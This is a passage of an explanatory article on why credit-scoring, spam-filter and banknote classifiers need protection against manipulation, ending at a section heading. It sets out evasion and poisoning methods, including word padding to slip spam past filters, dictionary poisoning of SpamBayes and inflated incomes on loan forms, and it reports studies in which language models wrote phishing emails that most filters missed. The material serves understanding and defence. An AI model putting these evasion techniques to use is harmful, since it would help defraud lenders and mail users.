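# Why classifiers for credit, spam and banknotes need protection against deliberate manipulation

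## Why would anyone try to fool a classifier?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes by a rule learned from examples. A learning algorithm can take several thousand old emails labelled "spam" or "not spam" and produce a rule for labelling new ones. The rule works on features, which are measured or reported properties of an input, such as how often a word occurs in a message, an applicant's stated income, or how a strip of a banknote reflects infrared light. Many classifiers turn the features into a score and compare it with a decision threshold, the score at which the answer switches from refuse to accept.

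A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets through something bad, such as a forged note, and a false rejection blocks something good, such as a message the recipient wanted. When a program sorts photographs of leaves by species, hardly anyone has a stake in its errors. In credit scoring, spam filtering and banknote authentication, someone does, and that person can often change the classifier's input.

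### Loans, messages and banknotes

A lender's classifier estimates the risk that an applicant will not repay, using what the applicant reports, such as income, and what the lender can look up, such as the repayment history held by a credit bureau. The estimate leads to an approval or a refusal, so an applicant who would otherwise be refused can get a loan if the classifier is wrong. In 2025 supervisors from the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities held workshops with 13 banks about their use of AI. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that these banks score credit mainly with models built from decision trees, which pass each applicant through a series of questions about the features. The banks' answers in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) show that the model usually supports a human decision, but some banks let it decide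 small retail loans alone, in which case no person may ever read a false entry.

A spam filter uses a message's words, links and sender details to decide whether it goes to the inbox or the spam folder, and a spammer profits when the filter gets it wrong. Wen (2024) reports in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users and blocks over 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. These are the company's own figures, and together they imply that up to about 10,000 bad messages a minute could still arrive, which is enough for a spammer to make a living.

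A banknote machine uses sensors to sort each piece of paper it receives as genuine, suspect or unrecognisable. A forger who gets a counterfeit note accepted as genuine can have real money credited to a bank account. Some machines also pay out one customer's deposited notes to the next. Under the ECB's *Procedures for testing banknote handling machine types*, only machine types that have passed a central bank's test may check the euro notes that customers get back from such machines. The forger has much the same incentive to fool the machine whether engineers wrote its sorting rule by hand or had an algorithm learn it.

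### What a test score assumes

Developers usually measure a classifier by holding back part of their labelled data, training on the rest, and counting how many held-back cases it gets right. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) point out that this procedure assumes stationarity, meaning that inputs in operation follow the same distribution as the data collected during design. This assumption is reasonable for classifying leaves, but it fails once people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. Holding back more data from the same collection doesn't solve the problem, because the collection contains no examples of that changed behaviour.

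*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers got around early filters. Naive Bayes filters, a simple type that adds up the evidence for and against spam word by word, did well at first. Spammers then learned to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Developers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers found new ones.

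Data can also shift for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as rising incomes, changing slang or a recession, and developers can retrain for that kind of drift. Dalvi and colleagues instead describe a change that depends on the classifier itself, and *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) makes the same point about people who adjust their features to get a better decision. A lender that replaces its scoring rule may therefore receive different applications from those it used to train the new rule, because applicants now have a different rule to satisfy.

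Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that an attacker can search for a single input that causes a mistake and then send it repeatedly. Suppose a filter misses one spam message in a thousand on its test set, an error rate of 0.1%. If a spammer finds a message that gets through and sends a million copies, the filter's error rate on those copies is 100% until somebody changes the filter.

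The ECB's test results for banknote machines come with a warning that a pass shows only that the machine caught the counterfeits in the test deck on the day of the test. Central banks renew the deck about every two months because forgers keep producing new counterfeits.

People who try to fool a classifier need not be criminals. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to select pupils, some parents would soon buy books that nobody read. The original correlation was real, but it held among families who had no reason to buy books for show. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure loses its value once people have a reason to aim at it.

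### The vocabulary of attack

*Evasion* means changing an input so that a trained classifier gives the wrong answer. For example, a spammer might misspell the words that a filter looks for. The altered message is called an *adversarial example*. *Poisoning* happens earlier and corrupts the examples from which the classifier learns. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes a 2008 case in which researchers added spam padded with long runs of ordinary words to a filter's training data. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to reject legitimate mail. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops lets a model keep learning automatically after deployment. This prevents the most direct form of poisoning, but a model that is later retrained on the bank's own loan records will still learn from whatever those records contain.

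*Gaming* means changing one's features to get a better decision without changing the quality that the features are meant to measure. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) gives the example of loan applicants who open or close credit cards and bank accounts to raise their credit scores without improving their ability to repay. Hardt and colleagues use the word only for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, which separates gaming from fraud. Gaming also differs from improvement. An applicant who pays off a debt before applying changes a feature but also lowers the lender's risk.

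Whether a classifier is secure depends on who is attacking it. A *threat model* describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, which Biggio and colleagues call the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A threat model for a deposit machine might assume that the forger wants credit for a false note, does not know which security features the sensors check, and can choose the paper and ink but cannot change the software. The machine may be much less safe if any of these assumptions changes, for instance if the forger gets a machine of the same type to take apart.

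Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model in full, as a lender's employee with a copy of the scoring formula might. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, like a spammer who sends trial messages to his own account and checks which folder they land in. Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that earlier work on spam unrealistically assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge, and showed how an attacker without it could learn enough about a simple filter to attack it. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, but white-box attacks are still worth studying because they show the worst case a defender could face.

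Real attackers may need little theory. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate a trusted site to steal passwords). Among 4,600 pages the detector was uncertain about, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than by using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

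What an attacker can change matters as much as what the attacker knows. A *mutable feature* is one the attacker can change, such as the income stated on a form, but not the credit bureau's record of past defaults. A *feasible change* leaves the record, message or note valid and consistent. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on data arranged in rows and columns, and lists the requirements for a loan record. An age must be a whole number in a sensible range, a category must be one that exists, and the total debt must equal the sum of the mortgage and the card debt.

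Messages are less tightly constrained. A spammer can rewrite nearly everything, but a message that no longer sells the product is worthless even if it arrives. Hardt and colleagues count this loss as part of the *manipulation cost*, which is the money, effort or lost purpose involved in changing a feature by a given amount. Removing a link to malicious software from a message has a high manipulation cost because the link was the reason for sending it.

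### One false entry on a loan form

A small invented example shows how these ideas fit together. A lender computes

score = 0.05 × income (in thousands) − 0.10 × debt-to-income ratio (in percent)

and approves at 1.0 or more. The ratio is yearly debt payments divided by yearly income. An applicant who earns 40 and pays 6 a year on debts has a ratio of 15%. The score is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the lender refuses.

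Now the applicant states an income of 50 and changes nothing else. The ratio falls to 12%, the score becomes 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, and the lender approves. A stated income of about 46.1 would have been enough, because the score for a stated income of *x* is 0.05*x* − 60/*x*, which reaches 1.0 at *x* = 10 + √1300.

| Stated income | Debt payments | Ratio | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (true) | 6 | 15.0% | 0.50 | refuse |
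| 46.1 | 6 | 13.0% | 1.00 | approve |
| 50 | 6 | 12.0% | 1.30 | approve |

An overstatement of 15% is enough, and the applicant is exactly as able to repay as before.

The applicant falsified one field, but two features changed. If the ratio had stayed at 15%, the applicant would have needed to claim the full 50 to reach the threshold, so the link between the fields made a smaller lie sufficient. The link can also expose a careless forger. A record with an income of 50, debt payments of 6 and a ratio of 15% is inconsistent, and a line of code that recalculates the ratio will catch it. Anyone who forges the whole record has to make the ratio match the income.

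The other way to reach 1.0 is to leave the income at 40 and hide a third of the debt payments, reducing them from 6 to 4. But the credit bureau may report the debts whatever the applicant writes, so income is the easier figure to falsify. A lender that checked stated incomes against an independent record would prevent applicants from overstating them, without changing the formula.

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, imagined a bank customer who expects to be refused a loan and gives false information to mislead the model, while keeping the application credible to an expert who might read it. They reasoned that a loan officer checks income closely but barely looks at minor details, such as the number of pets, so a clever attacker would leave the income alone and alter those details. Their algorithm weighted each feature by how closely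 an expert would check it, then searched for a change that flipped the model's decision while keeping the weighted size of the change small. On four public credit datasets, it succeeded against neural networks in 86% to 97% of cases.

Dyrmishi and colleagues credit this work with first drawing attention to the weakness in tabular models, although spam researchers had already spent fifteen years working on filters whose inputs are also rows of numbers. The work is weak evidence about real lenders because the attack was white-box, the weights came from each feature's correlation with the outcome, and no loan officer looked at the altered records. The algorithm kept every feature within its observed range but did not keep related features consistent, so it could have produced the self-contradicting record above.

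### When a classifier becomes a target

A classifier needs protection against manipulation when someone gains from its errors, can alter its input, and can try again after a failure. Many banknote machines run two classifiers on each note. One checks whether the note is genuine, and the other checks whether it is too worn to go back into circulation. Forgers work hard to defeat the authenticity check, but hardly anyone profits from getting a worn note past the fitness check. The ECB's test is accordingly stricter on authenticity. A machine type fails if it accepts a single counterfeit from the test deck as genuine, but it may classify up to 5% of the worn notes as fit.

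Someone who would gain a lot by fooling a classifier may still be unable to change its input. If a credit model used only the bureau's records and the bank's own account data, applicants would have little to falsify, though they could still game the model without lying, by opening and closing accounts.

The three systems differ most in how easily an attacker can try again. A trial message costs a spammer almost nothing, and the spammer can learn within minutes whether it got through. A forger risks a note on each attempt, and at a deposit machine an account as well, since the ECB tests whether such machines link every suspect note to the account holder. A borrower applies for few loans, but the lender judges every applicant by the same formula, so a false figure that worked for one will work for others in the same position. The lender may not learn that the figure was false until the payments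 stop.

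## What does a wrong answer cost, and who pays?

A lender, a mailbox provider or a bank sets the decision threshold, but much of the cost of its errors falls on other people.

| Setting | Who pays for a false acceptance | Who pays for a false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | The lender loses money; the borrower has a debt they cannot repay; other borrowers may pay higher rates | The applicant goes without the loan or pays more elsewhere; the lender loses the interest |
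| Message | The mailbox owner or their employer loses time, a password or money | The sender gets no reply; the recipient misses something they wanted |
| Banknote | Whoever holds the note when somebody recognises it loses its face value | The owner waits for their money; banks and central banks pay for a second check |

### Borrowers, mailbox owners and shopkeepers

An applicant who overstates their income may get a loan they can't afford. If they default, they can lose their savings, the car or house that secured the loan, and the chance to borrow cheaply again.

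Honest borrowers also pay if the lender passes its losses on. Suppose a lender pays 4% a year for its funds and loses the whole loan whenever a borrower defaults. If 2 borrowers in 100 default, it must charge 6.1% to break even, because 1.04 / 0.98 = 1.061. If 3 default, the rate rises to 7.2%. On a loan of €10,000, the extra default costs each honest borrower about €110 a year. Lenders usually recover part of a bad loan, so the real effect would be smaller.

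A false rejection does more harm when the lender also suspects fraud. In one complaint to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, a lender had received a car-finance application in a man's name with altered bank statements. It reported him to the fraud database run by Cifas, a fraud prevention service. Cifas members must have reasonable grounds before they record a fraud marker against someone. A mistaken marker can affect that person's applications to other lenders, whereas a plain refusal affects only one loan.

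An email that a spam filter wrongly accepts may waste a second of the recipient's time or let a fraudster empty a company's account. If the filter wrongly rejects a message, often nobody notices, because the sender assumes it arrived and the recipient doesn't know to look for it. A spam folder reduces this harm because the recipient can still find the message there. The mailbox provider suffers little direct harm from either error, though it may lose users if it makes too many.

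The ECB's *Anti-counterfeiting* states that a person who accepts a forged banknote receives no compensation, and that knowingly passing it on is a crime. A shopkeeper who takes a forged €50 note for €30 of goods therefore loses the goods and €20 in change. The German Bundesbank's *Counterfeit Money* advises shops not to hand over goods before they have valid payment. German banks must keep any note they suspect is counterfeit, and can be fined up to €100,000 for failing to seize or report counterfeits.

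The owner of a genuine note that looks suspicious gets the money back once an expert has confirmed it, so the loss is mainly time. Under the ECB's rules for deposit machines, *Classification and treatment of euro banknotes by customer-operated machines*, a machine keeps a suspected counterfeit without crediting the customer, and the bank has up to 20 working days to hand it over for checking. If the machine recognises a note but can't clearly confirm all its security features, usually because the note is worn, the machine keeps it but the bank may credit the customer at once. That spares the customer the wait, and the burden falls on the people who check the notes. The ECB's *Decision (EU) 2019/2195 of the European Central Bank* (2019) noted that authentic notes were going to central banks unnecessarily, and allowed banks to run doubtful notes through a second machine first.

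A false acceptance can also pass the loss to another customer. If a machine accepts a forged note and later pays it out, the customer who receives it has a worthless note and no claim to compensation. The bank may have lost nothing, even though the forger has been paid.

### How large are the losses?

Euro counterfeits are rare. According to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026), central banks withdrew about 444,000 in 2025, 20% fewer than in 2024. That is 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation. About 80% were €20 or €50 notes. The ECB's breakdown by denomination implies an average face value of about €51 and a total of roughly €23 million. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* reports 30,007 counterfeits in Germany in the first half of 2026, with a total face value of €1.75 million.

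These figures cover counterfeiting in general. They exclude undetected forgeries and include many notes that no machine would accept. The ECB says most counterfeits have no security features or very poor imitations of them, and the Bundesbank keeps finding notes printed with the words "movie money" or "prop copy". Such notes succeed because busy cashiers don't look at them closely.

Losses from email fraud are much larger. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing in 2025, with losses of $215.8 million, an average of about $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise, in which a criminal tricks a company into sending a payment to the wrong account, led to only 24,768 complaints but losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint.

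The FBI's categories fit spam filters only loosely. Its definition of phishing includes text messages and telephone calls. Each complaint has a single crime type, so a phishing email that led to an investment fraud may appear under investment fraud. Business email compromise often starts from a genuine account that a criminal has taken over, and a message from a known colleague's account gives a filter few grounds to block it. The report doesn't show how many harmful messages passed through a filter, or how many of those the sender had altered to get past it. It also doesn't count wanted messages that filters hid, since nobody reports those to the police.

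The most recent figures for loans come from companies that sell fraud detection. Baynes (2026), in *A new category leads mortgage fraud risk gains in Q3*, reports that the analytics firm Cotality found signs of fraud in 1 in 112 US mortgage applications in the third quarter of 2026. The rate was 1 in 42 for investment properties and 1 in 27 for multifamily buildings. Cotality partly blames generative AI, which makes it easy to alter documents well enough to fool a human reviewer.

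Cotality's release for the previous quarter, *Mortgage fraud risk rises due to high mortgage rates* (2026), gave an overall rate of 1 in 119 and explained the method. A predictive scoring program reads each application and raises alerts, for example when someone who claims to be a first-time buyer appears to own a home already. The 1 in 112 figure therefore comes from another classifier, which itself wrongly flags some legitimate applications. Cotality doesn't say how many of the flagged applications turned out to be fraudulent.

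Other countries' figures are no easier to interpret. Equifax Canada's *First-Party Fraud Rises Amidst Economic Pressures* (2026) reports that the rate of first-party fraud, in which people misstate their own finances, rose 31% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. But Equifax Canada also found that fraud fell 12.5% in mortgage applications and 19.4% in car-loan applications. In Britain, Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) counts more than 444,000 cases in 2025, which matches the ECB's total only by coincidence. The British count covers every kind of fraud that Cifas members record, including the takeover of existing accounts. None of these sources separates fraud that got past a scoring model from fraud that got past a loan officer, so none can show how often attacks on credit models succeed.

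### From costs to a threshold

The usual way to weigh the two errors is to multiply the probability of each by its cost:

expected cost per input = P(bad and accepted) × *A* + P(good and rejected) × *R*

Here *A* is the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection. The formula also gives the best threshold. Suppose the classifier estimates that an input is bad with probability *p*. Accepting it costs *p* × *A* on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − *p*) × *R*. Rejection is cheaper when *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, which means when

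*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*)

A lender that loses €8,000 on a bad loan and earns €1,000 on a good one should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 1,000 / 9,000, or about 11%. An applicant who will probably repay can still be too risky, because one default cancels the profit on eight good loans.

With advertising spam, losing a wanted message is worse than seeing an unwanted advertisement. If it is 20 times as bad, the filter should hide a message only when the probability that it is spam exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. If accepting a phishing message is 1,000 times as bad as seeing an advertisement, the threshold for phishing falls to 20/1,020, or about 2%. A filter that uses one threshold for both will be too strict with advertisements or too lenient with phishing.

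The rule works only if *p* is accurate, and manipulation makes it inaccurate. In the earlier example, the applicant claimed an income of 50 instead of 40, which lowered the model's estimate of the risk but not the real risk. The lender can therefore approve the loan by mistake even if it has both costs right.

### Fourteen forged notes in a million

Rare forgeries make the arithmetic look odd. Take a million genuine notes and 14 forged ones, the proportion that the ECB reports, and a machine that catches 99.9% of forgeries and wrongly rejects 0.1% of genuine notes. (The ECB's figure compares a year's counterfeits with the notes in circulation, so the mix that a real machine receives may differ.)

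| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged notes | 13.986 | 0.014 | 14 |
| Genuine notes | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The machine rejects about 1,000 genuine notes to catch 14 forgeries, so about 1 rejected note in 72 is forged. If every forgery were a €50 note, the machine would stop about €700 of counterfeit money. On that basis alone, it would be worth running only if each false rejection cost less than 70 cents.

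Accuracy, the share of all notes that the machine judges correctly, is 99.9%. A machine that accepted every piece of paper would score higher, at 99.9986%, because it would be wrong only 14 times. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same problem in financial data. In one of its datasets, only 0.17% of card transactions are fraudulent, so a model that approves everything is right more than 99.8% of the time. The paper mainly uses PR-AUC instead of accuracy. PR-AUC combines the share of bad cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The problem is milder in ordinary lending, where about 20% of the loans in the paper's dataset from Lending Club, a US lender, ended in default.

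A bank would still be foolish to switch its machine off to avoid the 1,000 false rejections. Forgeries are rare partly because machines and people check for them, and the rate would soon rise above 14 per million once forgers learned that a machine accepted any note.

The average detection rate is also misleading once a forger repeats a design that passes, like the spammer who sent a million copies of one successful message. Suppose a forger deposits 86 copies of such a design among the same million notes. The machine then receives 100 forgeries. It catches the 14 ordinary ones and none of the copies, so its detection rate drops from 99.9% to 14% even though the machine hasn't changed. At €50 a note, the expected loss rises from 70 cents to €4,300, and it keeps growing until somebody notices the design and updates the machine.

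Germany's federal police (BKA) observe in *Information and Guidelines to follow for the Identification of Counterfeit Currency* that forgers generally put in only as much work as they think a note needs to pass. A forger whose notes already get through a machine gains nothing by changing them and can keep making the same ones. Russian banks suffered losses of this kind in 2013 (see the section on banknote machines). For a bank under attack, the number of copies that get through before it updates the machine matters more than the average detection rate.

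### Who pays when the threshold tightens

An institution losing money to fraud can set its classifier to reject more. Suppose a stricter setting raises the note machine's detection rate from 99.9% to 99.99% but also raises false rejections from 0.1% to 1%. The machine then rejects about 700,000 more genuine notes for each additional forgery it catches. The bank avoids the loss on the forgery, but its customers wait for their money. The stricter setting may also fail to stop the forger's 86 copies, because a design that reproduces every feature the sensors check may score as well as a genuine note.

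A lender's choice of threshold depends on whose costs it counts. Suppose that, in addition to the lender's costs above, a refused applicant who would have repaid loses €1,000, perhaps because they must borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Suppose also that a borrower who defaults loses €4,000 in fees and property.

| Costs counted | False acceptance | False rejection | Refuse above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
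| Lender only | €8,000 | €1,000 | 11.1% |
| Lender and refused applicant | €8,000 | €2,000 | 20.0% |
| Lender, refused applicant and defaulting borrower | €12,000 | €2,000 | 14.3% |

A lender that counts only its own costs would refuse an applicant with a 13% risk of default, but it should approve that applicant if it counts everybody's costs. At a 17% risk, adding only the applicant's loss from being refused would favour approval, but also adding the harm of default to the borrower favours refusal. These figures are invented, and a lender would find the borrower's costs hard to estimate, but leaving them out of the formula sets them at zero.

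Manipulation makes the shift worse because dishonest applicants can respond to a new threshold and honest ones often can't. In the earlier loan example, an applicant who earned 40 had to claim about 46.1 to reach the threshold of 1.0. Suppose the lender loses money on such applicants and raises the threshold to 1.3. The liar now has to claim 50, which is just as easy. An honest applicant who earns 48 and has the same debts scores 1.15, so the lender now refuses someone it would have approved under the old rule. Rules designed to withstand gaming can also burden honest applicants, as a later section explains.

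## How do spammers get past a filter, and can they corrupt what it learns?

Early statistical spam filters classified a message mainly by its words, all of which a spammer can choose. Naive Bayes, the simplest of these filters, shows why adding text to a message can get it delivered.

### How a filter adds up words

A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose a word appears in 7.4% of spam messages and 1% of legitimate ones. It is 7.4 times as common in spam, and the filter stores the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is +2.0. A word that appears in 20% of spam and 33% of legitimate mail gets −0.5. To judge a new message, the filter adds up the values of its words, together with a starting value for how much of all mail is spam:

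log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

A total of zero means that the message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, as if words occurred independently.

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so each message's score starts at zero, and that the filter blocks any message scoring above zero. A message contains two spam words that together add 4.0 to its score. The spammer adds harmless words that each lower the score by 0.5.

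| Harmless words added | Log-odds | Estimated chance of spam | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.0 | 98% | block |
| 4 | +2.0 | 88% | block |
| 8 | 0.0 | 50% | deliver, exactly at the threshold |
| 9 | −0.5 | 38% | deliver |

Adding nine harmless words gets the message past the filter by a small margin. The message still contains both spam words and makes the same offer. The filter cannot detect that the nine words are unrelated to the offer or to each other.

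A filter that protects legitimate mail by requiring more certainty before it blocks a message is easier to get past. The previous section's 95% threshold for advertising spam is about 3.0 in log-odds, so adding three harmless words would be enough. The spammer can also misspell a spam word. If the filter has never seen that misspelling, the word no longer adds +2.0 to the sum.

### The filter's best reply

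Dalvi and colleagues modelled this contest as a game in which the spammer earns a fixed amount for each spam message delivered and pays for each change to it. The spammer does best by making the cheapest set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, provided they cost less than the delivery earns. If every added word costs the same, the spammer adds the most legitimate-looking words first and stops once the message passes.

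The filter then adapts to the spammer's strategy. When a message looks legitimate, the adapted filter works out which spam messages a spammer could have disguised as exactly this one, and includes their probabilities when it estimates how likely the message is to be spam. Checking every possible original would take far too long. But each change has a downside for the spammer, who makes only the necessary ones. Undoing any one of them would make the message look like spam again, so the filter can look for disguises by undoing one change at a time.

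Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a mild penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages before any tampering. Once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. The adapted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adapted one missed 164.

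This recovery depends on the spammer behaving exactly as the filter predicts. In the small example, the adapted filter would flag the message with eight added words, because removing any one of them puts the score back above zero, but not the message with nine, because removing one leaves the score at zero, which still passes. The simulated spammer also knew all the filter's word values but did not know that the filter had adapted.

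Dalvi and colleagues also let the filter and the spammer take turns adapting to each other. With the heaviest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the game never settled. Harmless words that the spammer used heavily became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once those words were rare in spam again, the filter treated them as harmless, and the spammer went back to using them.

### How many good words a spammer needs

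Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), studied spammers who cannot see inside the filter. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first days of May 2004. Both filters add up word values, but the maximum entropy filter's training chooses all the values jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail. The table shows how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

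| How the spammer chooses words | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common English words, best list | none | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam, best list | none | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found by testing | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

Padding spam with random dictionary words backfired, because so many spammers had already done it that an average dictionary word had become a sign of spam.

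The tests in the last two rows started with a legitimate message and turned it into spam word by word until the filter's classification changed. The resulting message was so close to the threshold that one word could change the classification again, and the simulated spammer then tried dictionary words on it one at a time. Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

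The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but an attacker could get spam past it with nine well-chosen words. It gave a few words very large values, so an attacker who found those words needed few others. A provider that compared the two filters only on ordinary test data would have chosen the more vulnerable one.

Lowd and Meek considered having the filter deliberately give some wrong answers to confuse a spammer testing it, but rejected the idea because the spammer could repeat each test and average the results, while users would suffer the extra errors. They found only frequent retraining effective. Before retraining, their attacks, which padded spam with extra words, cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% to 87%, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99%. After they added padded spam to the training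 data, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. But the padding in the training and test messages came from the same word lists, so the experiment shows only that a filter can recover from words it has already seen spammers use. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers find new words.

### How retraining lets an attacker in

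A filter that retrains on incoming mail learns from messages that attackers wrote. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this to make SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, reject legitimate mail, the case mentioned earlier. The attacker did not have to break into a computer or falsify a label, because the damage came from ordinary words in spam messages that were correctly labelled as spam in the training data.

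SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before some smoothing, the score is

share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose a filter is trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and "quarterly" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's spam score is 0.1% / (0.1% + 1.0%), or 0.09, which makes it good evidence that a message is legitimate. If the filter then trains on 101 more spam messages, each containing a whole dictionary, "quarterly" appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.1%. Its score rises to 0.68, so it now counts as evidence of spam. The score of a word that already appeared in a third of all mail would barely change, but a filter recognises a person's legitimate mail largely by its less common words, and the dictionary contains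 thousands of those.

Nelson and colleagues started with 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on emails from the energy company Enron. They added messages containing 90,000 words that were common in Usenet discussion groups. When these made up 1% of the training messages, the SpamBayes filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Users would probably switch off such a filter and then see all the spam.

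The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training set, so a simple check on message length would have exposed them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged this but expected that attackers could adapt to such checks.

The researchers also tested a less noticeable attack, meant to block one particular message. In their example, a contractor wants a customer to miss a rival's bid, so the contractor sends the customer spam naming the rival and its products and staff. The filter learns to treat those words as suspicious. With 300 attack messages and an initial inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's decision on 60% of the 20 targets.

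One defence trained small filters with and without each new message, and discarded any message that made the results much worse. It caught every dictionary message and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the contractor's attack, because that attack affects only a message that has not yet arrived. A second defence reset the thresholds after each round of training. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but moved almost all the spam into the "unsure" category.

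Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier proposal to give little weight to any word that an attacker could easily guess. This would protect a person whose mail is full of unusual words, but an attacker such as a rival bidder can guess those words too.

Scale gives a large provider some protection. One percent of 10,000 messages is 100 emails, but sending one percent of the mail that reaches a service with billions of users would take an enormous campaign. The contractor's attack doesn't need that much mail if the filter learns separately for each user or company.

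### When a language model writes the message

Lowd and Meek predicted in 2005 that spammers could use a language model to turn a list of good words into plausible sentences. Large language models can now write the whole message so that the good words are part of the pitch.

Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *PiMRef*, had a language model write 14,672 phishing emails to 681 real researchers, based on their public profiles. Each email invited its target, in the name of a real organisation, to something relevant such as an internship. The team didn't send the emails, but ran them through several detectors, along with two collections of real phishing emails and one of legitimate mail. Two of the detectors, SpamAssassin and Rspamd, are widely used filters. The others come from research and include the team's own, PiMRef.

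| Detector | Legitimate mail wrongly flagged | Phishing caught, 2015–2023 | Phishing caught, 2023–2024 | Model-written phishing caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 0.8% | 2.5% | 8.1% | 0.15% |
| Rspamd | 3.9% | 50.6% | 46.7% | 0.3% |
| HelpHed (stacking version) | 14.6% | 91.5% | 86.3% | 96.3% |
| ChatSpamDetector (uses GPT-4) | 9.9% | 36.6% | 100% | 76.0% |
| PiMRef | 1.2% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 86.4% |

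Better writing may not be the main cause of Rspamd's fall from about half to almost nothing. The rules that fired most often in both SpamAssassin and Rspamd concerned technical faults, such as malformed addresses or a date in the past, and the model-written emails had few of these. Both filters also ran with default settings on messages that had no live links and had never passed through a real mail system, so they lacked evidence that a working mail server would have. HelpHed did better on the new emails than on the old ones, but it would hide about one legitimate message in seven.

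PiMRef finds the organisation that the sender claims to represent, looks up its real email domains, and raises an alarm if the sender's domain isn't among them and the message asks the reader to do something. Having a model polish the wording does not help the attacker, because the sender's domain still won't belong to the organisation.

In *SoK* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues tested ten detectors, including PiMRef, on messages from many sources, using a measure on which 1 is perfect classification and 0 is guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on model-written messages than on human-written ones, and the best fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two groups of messages came from different collections, so differences other than authorship may explain some of the gap.

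Chen and colleagues avoided that problem in another comparison, in which they had the same 1,600 phishing messages reworded in different ways. The detector SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewording mostly swapped in synonyms and 0.46 when a language model rewrote the messages freely. Another detector, ScamLLM, fell from 0.57 to 0.01. The results also depended on which language model wrote the messages. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing messages that DeepSeek wrote from the same instructions as other models, while a detector built from decision trees caught 87.8%. A filter's results on messages from one language model are therefore a poor guide to how it will handle messages from another.

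PiMRef scored about 0.1 on the reworded messages, far below what its developers' results suggest. This may be because many collections contain only the text of a message, and PiMRef can't check a sender without an address.

### Words that only the filter reads

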